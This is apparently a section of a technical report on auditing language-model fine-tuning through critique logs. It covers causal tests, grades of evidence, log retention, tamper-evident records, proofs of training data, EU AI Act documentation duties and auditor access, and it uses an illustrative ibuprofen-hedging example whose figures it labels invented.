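1. **Compare checkpoints.** Sample answers from the checkpoints before and after each stage, on thousands of ordinary prompts and with every system prompt used in training. Include subjects other than medicine, and count words as well as broad traits, because a benchmark score would not reveal a goblin.
2. **Cluster the changes.** Grouping the changed answers can reveal habits nobody thought to measure, which is how Xiao and Aranguri found OLMo 2's harmful compliance. Then look for shared features in the training prompts behind each habit. Murray and colleagues did this for Tülu 3's habit of answering formally worded questions with code. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of the uses came from a single coding dataset.
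3. **Compare rewarded with unrewarded outputs.** For each feature f, compute the average score with f minus the average score without it, among answers to the same prompt. Then repeat this among answers the critic should have treated alike. In the guard-dog example, the difference is 0.31 overall but zero among answers with a warning, so the guard dogs owe their advantage to the warnings.
4. **List candidates absent from the critiques.** Search the critiques for each remaining feature and keep those that no critique discusses. Add causes that have no visible feature, such as which models wrote and scored the answers, whether they share a base model with the student, and whether an earlier model's outputs entered the fine-tuning data.
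5. **Test the candidates.** Edit a visible feature out of the stored answers and score them again, then retrain with that feature's advantage removed. For a possible hidden trait, replace the model that wrote or scored the answers. Each retraining needs a matched control.

The first three steps involve many comparisons, so some candidates will be false alarms. If an auditor screens 200 features at the 5% level and none of them has changed, about ten will appear to have changed. Bhalla and colleagues kept only effects that had the same direction in both halves of the data, but pure noise would pass that check half the time. The auditor should choose the candidates on one set of prompts and confirm them on another before doing any retraining.

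## What a training audit can conclude from a critique log

By this stage, the auditor may have rerun the reviser, ranked the log's entries, retrained the model and looked for causes outside the log. These tests support claims of different strengths, so the auditor should conclude no more from each test than it shows.

### Grades of evidence

| Evidence | What the auditor found | What the auditor may write |
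|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The entry is in the log, and its fingerprint matches | "The log contains a critique of the ibuprofen answer for lacking a caveat." |
| Followed | The revision makes the change the critique asked for | "The revision added a caveat." |
| Content mattered | Matched critiques have a different effect from generic ones and from none | "The reviser added a warning in 90% of attempts with this critique, 72% with a generic one and 70% with none." |
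| Attribution passed its controls | The ranking beats simple baselines and predicts the results of small retraining runs | "Influence estimates point to the critiqued examples as a likely source of the hedging." |
| Retraining changed the behavior | A retrained model differs from a matched control | "A model retrained without these examples hedged less than one retrained without as many random examples." |
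| Held across seeds | The difference is larger than chance variation between runs | "The difference averaged 13 points, with three seeds per condition." |

(The 72% is invented, like the example's other figures.)

In the medical example, the evidence about the critiqued examples reaches the last row, because the 13-point difference in hedging was too large to be chance. The evidence about the critiques themselves is weaker. They changed the revisions, but when the model was retrained without them, hedging fell by only 6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The auditor could write: "Training on the critiqued examples raised hedging by about 13 points. The critiques led the reviser to add more warnings, but we ran too few seeds to establish whether this made the model hedge more."

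The auditor still can't write that the ibuprofen critique made the model hedge, because the retraining tested the entries as a group. For a single entry, the auditor will usually have no evidence beyond the reruns of the reviser.

An auditor doesn't have to collect the evidence in this order. Retraining can establish that the examples mattered even if no attribution method works on the model. A negative result from testing the reviser can also make some retraining unnecessary. If warnings are equally common in revisions made with and without critiques, and the filters treat both sets alike, the critiques can't have raised hedging by putting more warnings into the training set.

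A null result from retraining needs careful wording too. With three seeds per condition and a standard deviation of 3 points, a measured difference of zero has a confidence interval of about 7 points either way. The auditor can write "We found no effect, but we could rule out only effects larger than about 7 points." Writing "The critiques had no effect" would not be justified. Even with a hundred seeds, that claim could be wrong, because other examples may have taught the same habit.

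### What the log has to store

Each test depends on particular records, and developers can't always recreate them later.

| Missing item | What the auditor can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Full text of prompts, critiques, revisions and rollouts | Rerun the reviser, compute gradients for the entry or retrain on the original data |
| First answer | Ask for a new revision with a different critique or none |
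| Reviser's version, instruction and decoding settings | Attribute a changed revision to the critique and not to a changed reviser |
| Critic's version, prompt and any reasoning before the critique | Recompute scores with the critique altered, or check whether the critic had already chosen |
| Rules for filtering, weighting and clamping | Work out what the training set would have been without the critiques |
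| Scores of every rollout in a group | Recompute the advantages in GRPO |
| Order of training | Estimate influence step by step or replay the run |
| Checkpoints, with the optimizer's state | Measure behavior before and after a stage, or retrain from the right starting point |
| Seeds | Replay the particular run that produced the model |
| Discarded critiques | Find out how often the reviser ignored the critic, or whether someone chose the entries |

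Losing the seeds does less damage than losing the checkpoints, because the auditor can still train with new seeds and compare averages. Even with the original seed, hardware noise prevents two runs from ending with exactly the same weights (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*).

Text also takes up little storage. At 4 kilobytes per entry, the roughly 731,000 revisions in Constitutional AI would take up about 3 gigabytes with their prompts, answers and critiques. One checkpoint of a 52-billion-parameter model takes 104 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and saving the optimizer's running averages can multiply that several times. A developer short of storage should therefore keep all the text and save fewer checkpoints, but always keep the one from just before training on the critiqued data.

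Privacy is a better reason for not storing text. A real user's question about ibuprofen might mention their illnesses. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that logs favor metadata over raw text. When their software logs a request to a deployed model, it stores hashes of the request and the response, with an optional short preview. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a text is the one the developers logged, but only if someone still has the text, which is why the BehaviorTrace tests had to use regenerated rollouts.

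The two needs are compatible. Ojewale and colleagues also describe trails in which a hash or redacted summary points to a fuller internal log with stricter access controls. The full text of critiques could stay in such a log. Developers could remove names and other identifying details before training, so that the stored text matches the training text exactly.

### Selective and after-the-fact records

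A log can mislead an auditor even if every entry is accurate, because other entries may have been discarded. Suppose a critic asks for a warning in 1,000 answers, and the reviser adds one 70% of the time whatever the critic writes. The developers discard the 300 revisions that lack a warning, along with their critiques. In the remaining 700 entries, the reviser appears to have followed every critique, although the critiques had no effect. With the discarded entries, the auditor would see that only 70% of the revisions included a warning. Rerunning the reviser without critiques would produce the same rate, which would show that the critiques hadn't raised it.

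A critique can also be written after the revision. A developer might give a model the original and revised answers and ask what was wrong with the original. The resulting critique would probably match the revision better than one written beforehand, because the model was given both answers, but it can't have caused the changes. Timestamps are good evidence of which came first only if the developer didn't control them.

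The hash chain in Ojewale and colleagues' software makes later changes to the log harder to hide. But someone who controls the whole file can edit the ibuprofen critique and recompute every later fingerprint so that the chain still passes the check. Deleting entries from the end also leaves a valid chain.

The auditor needs a copy of an earlier fingerprint that the developer couldn't alter to detect either change. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding a cryptographic signature for each writer or anchoring the log to an outside timestamping or transparency service. If the developer had recorded the latest fingerprint with such a service before fine-tuning began, the auditor could establish that the critiques existed by then. The timeline would still only be "complete relative to the stored log", as Ojewale and colleagues write.

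### Proofs of training data

A log might be authentic but describe data the developers never used. Choi and colleagues propose checking this with a training transcript, which consists of the data, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The auditor can retrain a short segment between two checkpoints and see whether the result is close to the second one.

A cheaper check relies on the fact that a model briefly overfits to text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this as

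M(d, W) = average loss on unseen data − loss on d

where d is a training example and W a checkpoint. Suppose the loss on unseen data is 3.0 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on the ibuprofen revision falls from 2.9 to 2.6. M rises from 0.1 to 0.4, which suggests that the model trained on the revision between those checkpoints. One example is noisy, so the test uses many.

They also tie the order of training to the data:

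s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is a hash function, ∘ joins the hashes, s_rand is a number the developer picks, and s is the seed that determines the order. If the developer later replaced the ibuprofen revision, the seed would change and give a different order, which wouldn't match the checkpoints.

Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the compute used for training, not counting any retraining of segments. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses small additions of data. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until training is under way.

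*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that developers use to build the evidence during training. The system records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the data at each update, and replays a random 1% of the updates to check them. With this system, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long. An auditor can then check whether a particular example was in the training data.

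Replaying 1% of the updates catches widespread cheating much more reliably than a single false entry. If k updates used undeclared data, the chance that the replays miss all of them is

(1 − 0.01)^k

which is 99% for one update, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. An auditor can therefore be more confident that the log describes the critiqued data as a whole than that it is right about the ibuprofen entry.

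The checks an auditor can run also depend on what the developer discloses. If the developer shares the model and the training data, an auditor can use Liu and Sharma's system to check both what the training data was and whether it included a particular test set. If the developer shares only the model's weights, the system can show that the developer didn't train on that test set, but not what the training data was. If the auditor can only query the model, the system can't show either.

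Cryptographic proofs could reveal less of the developer's data to auditors. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of any function of the dataset and weights. For example, an auditor might ask how many revisions contain a warning without seeing any of them. These proofs are still slow. Liu and Sharma cite one method that takes up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

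In the revision route, all of these methods have a gap, because the critique isn't part of the training data. A perfect proof would show that the model trained on the ibuprofen revision, but not whether the critique came before it. In the context and imitation routes, the proof would also cover the critique's text. In all three routes, the proof would leave open why the model hedges, since training on irrelevant critiques would produce an equally valid proof.

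Proofs of training data may be more useful for the retraining test. A developer who runs the control could use Liu and Sharma's certificate to prove that the run excluded the critiqued examples. The certificate wouldn't reveal other control runs that the developer chose not to report, so the auditor should fix the seeds in advance.

### What EU rules require

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must prepare. They must describe the training methods, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and what the model is designed to optimize for. They must also state where the data came from, how they selected and filtered it, and how many data points it contains. Providers of models with systemic risk (the Act's term for risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely) must add their evaluation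 results and, where applicable, a detailed description of measures such as alignment and fine-tuning.

Annex XI doesn't require evidence that any of these measures caused a change in behavior. A developer could give a rationale by writing "We trained on critiqued answers to make the model more careful about medicines", even if the critiques had no effect. The annex also doesn't mention keeping individual critiques.

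The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) gives more detail on how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, though CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the legal certainty it offers as a strong incentive. The chapter includes a documentation form, which recommends 400 words on the training process and 200 on how and why the developers made their main design choices. Its sample description has a model trained on human preferences "to align the model with human values", but the form has no question about whether the training achieved that purpose.

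Signatories keep old versions of this documentation for 10 years after the model goes on the market and protect the documentation from unintended alterations. These duties apply to the completed form or its equivalent, so a developer could delete the critique log and still satisfy them.

The code's safety chapter comes closer to requiring an explanation of causes. Under Measure 9.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories report the chain of events behind a serious incident. They also provide a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. If the ibuprofen model seriously harmed someone by leaving out a warning, its training could be one of those factors.

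Measure 9.2 requires a causal explanation, but only after a serious incident and only to the best of the signatory's knowledge. It doesn't specify an experiment, a control or a standard of proof, so a signatory could cite the critique log in its analysis without having tested whether the critiques affected the model's behavior. For ordinary behavior changes, such as more hedging, neither Annex XI nor the transparency chapter requires any causal explanation.

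The Act's logging rule for high-risk systems, Article 12, has a different purpose, which Ojewale and colleagues describe as letting regulators verify that a system operated as intended. A log of a medical assistant's answers to patients could show that the assistant hedges more than before, but the log wouldn't contain the training data needed to find out why.

### What different kinds of access allow

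| What the auditor has | Tests this makes possible | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | Check critiques for accuracy and compliance, and look for duplicates or signs of selection | The revision followed the critique |
| Log, with queries to the critic and reviser | Change the critique and compare revisions or labels | The critique's content mattered to the revision or score |
| Log, with the model's weights and checkpoints | Measure the behavior change and estimate influence | Attribution points to the examples |
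| Log, weights and paid retraining | Train matched models with and without the critiques | The critiques changed the behavior, across seeds |

Querying the reviser can help an auditor more than full access to the trained model. Without the reviser, an auditor can't determine whether the critique produced the warning, even with all of the hedging model's weights. If the auditor can send text to an old version of the reviser, they can test this in an afternoon. Developers should therefore preserve the critic and the reviser along with the trained model.

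*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access to a model into three levels. Black-box access allows only queries, grey-box access adds some internal information such as log-probabilities, and white-box access adds gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model. It reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access. They can also have little time, as when two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

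With white-box access and the log, an auditor could estimate influence. A removal test requires a checkpoint from before the model trained on the critiqued examples, the rest of the training data, and enough compute for several seeds. Permission to fine-tune the final model isn't enough, because that model has already trained on those examples. The 24 runs in the hedging audit would be hard to fit into a week.

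The code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues criticize it for not defining the term. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code's appendices include gradients and activations among their examples of adequate access. Such access would help an auditor, but it is meant for assessing systemic risks, and an unexplained rise in hedging probably isn't one.

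Developers worry that outside access will leak trade secrets and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, controlled interfaces and a dedicated contact person could reduce these problems. For a retraining audit, the developer could also keep the weights and run the experiments itself, while the auditor chooses the conditions, the seeds and the test questions. This would give weaker evidence than independent retraining, but much stronger evidence than reading the log.

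### Whether the logs are worth keeping

Most of the tests are impossible without a critique log, which is the best argument for keeping one. An auditor can also use the log to decide what to test. If thousands of critiques are about missing caveats, the auditor has good reason to measure hedging first. Without the log, the auditor would have to pick out hedging from everything else that changed.

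An auditor can use a log to identify a bad critic even if nobody knows what effect the critic had. The auditor can count factual errors in the critiques, look for contradictions between critiques and scores, and check whether the critic flags missing caveats in answers that have them. Developers can then fix the critic before it produces more training data, without waiting for a causal study.

A critique log can also help assign responsibility. Ojewale and colleagues' software records who approved a dataset or a release, their reasons and any conditions. A similar entry for the critic's prompt would show who decided to penalize answers without caveats. That person is answerable for the decision whether or not it caused the hedging, but blaming them for the hedging would require the causal tests.

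The argument against logs is that people will treat them as explanations. An entry with a complaint, a correction and a date looks like a complete account of why the model changed, but that account can be badly wrong. It would have been wrong for the larger reviser in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, which needed feedback for few of its corrections. A tamper-evident log might make the problem worse if readers take proof that the critiques are authentic as proof that they caused the changes.

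There is little direct evidence about how often this happens. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, interviewed 10 people who built or used machine learning systems in fields such as health and recruitment. None used training data attribution. One developer of health systems found explanation tools useful for winning customers' support, and a doctor doubted there would be time to look at explanations even if they were available. A persuasive explanation could plausibly go unchecked in these conditions. But Nguyen and colleagues recruited this small sample from their own contacts, and the interviews weren't about critique logs.

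The risk of false confidence is a better reason to change how people present logs than to delete them. Developers could label each explanation with the strongest evidence for it. A reader of the ibuprofen entry would then see "followed, not tested for effect" next to the critique. Deleting the log would remove the misleading explanation, but it would also prevent anyone from testing it.
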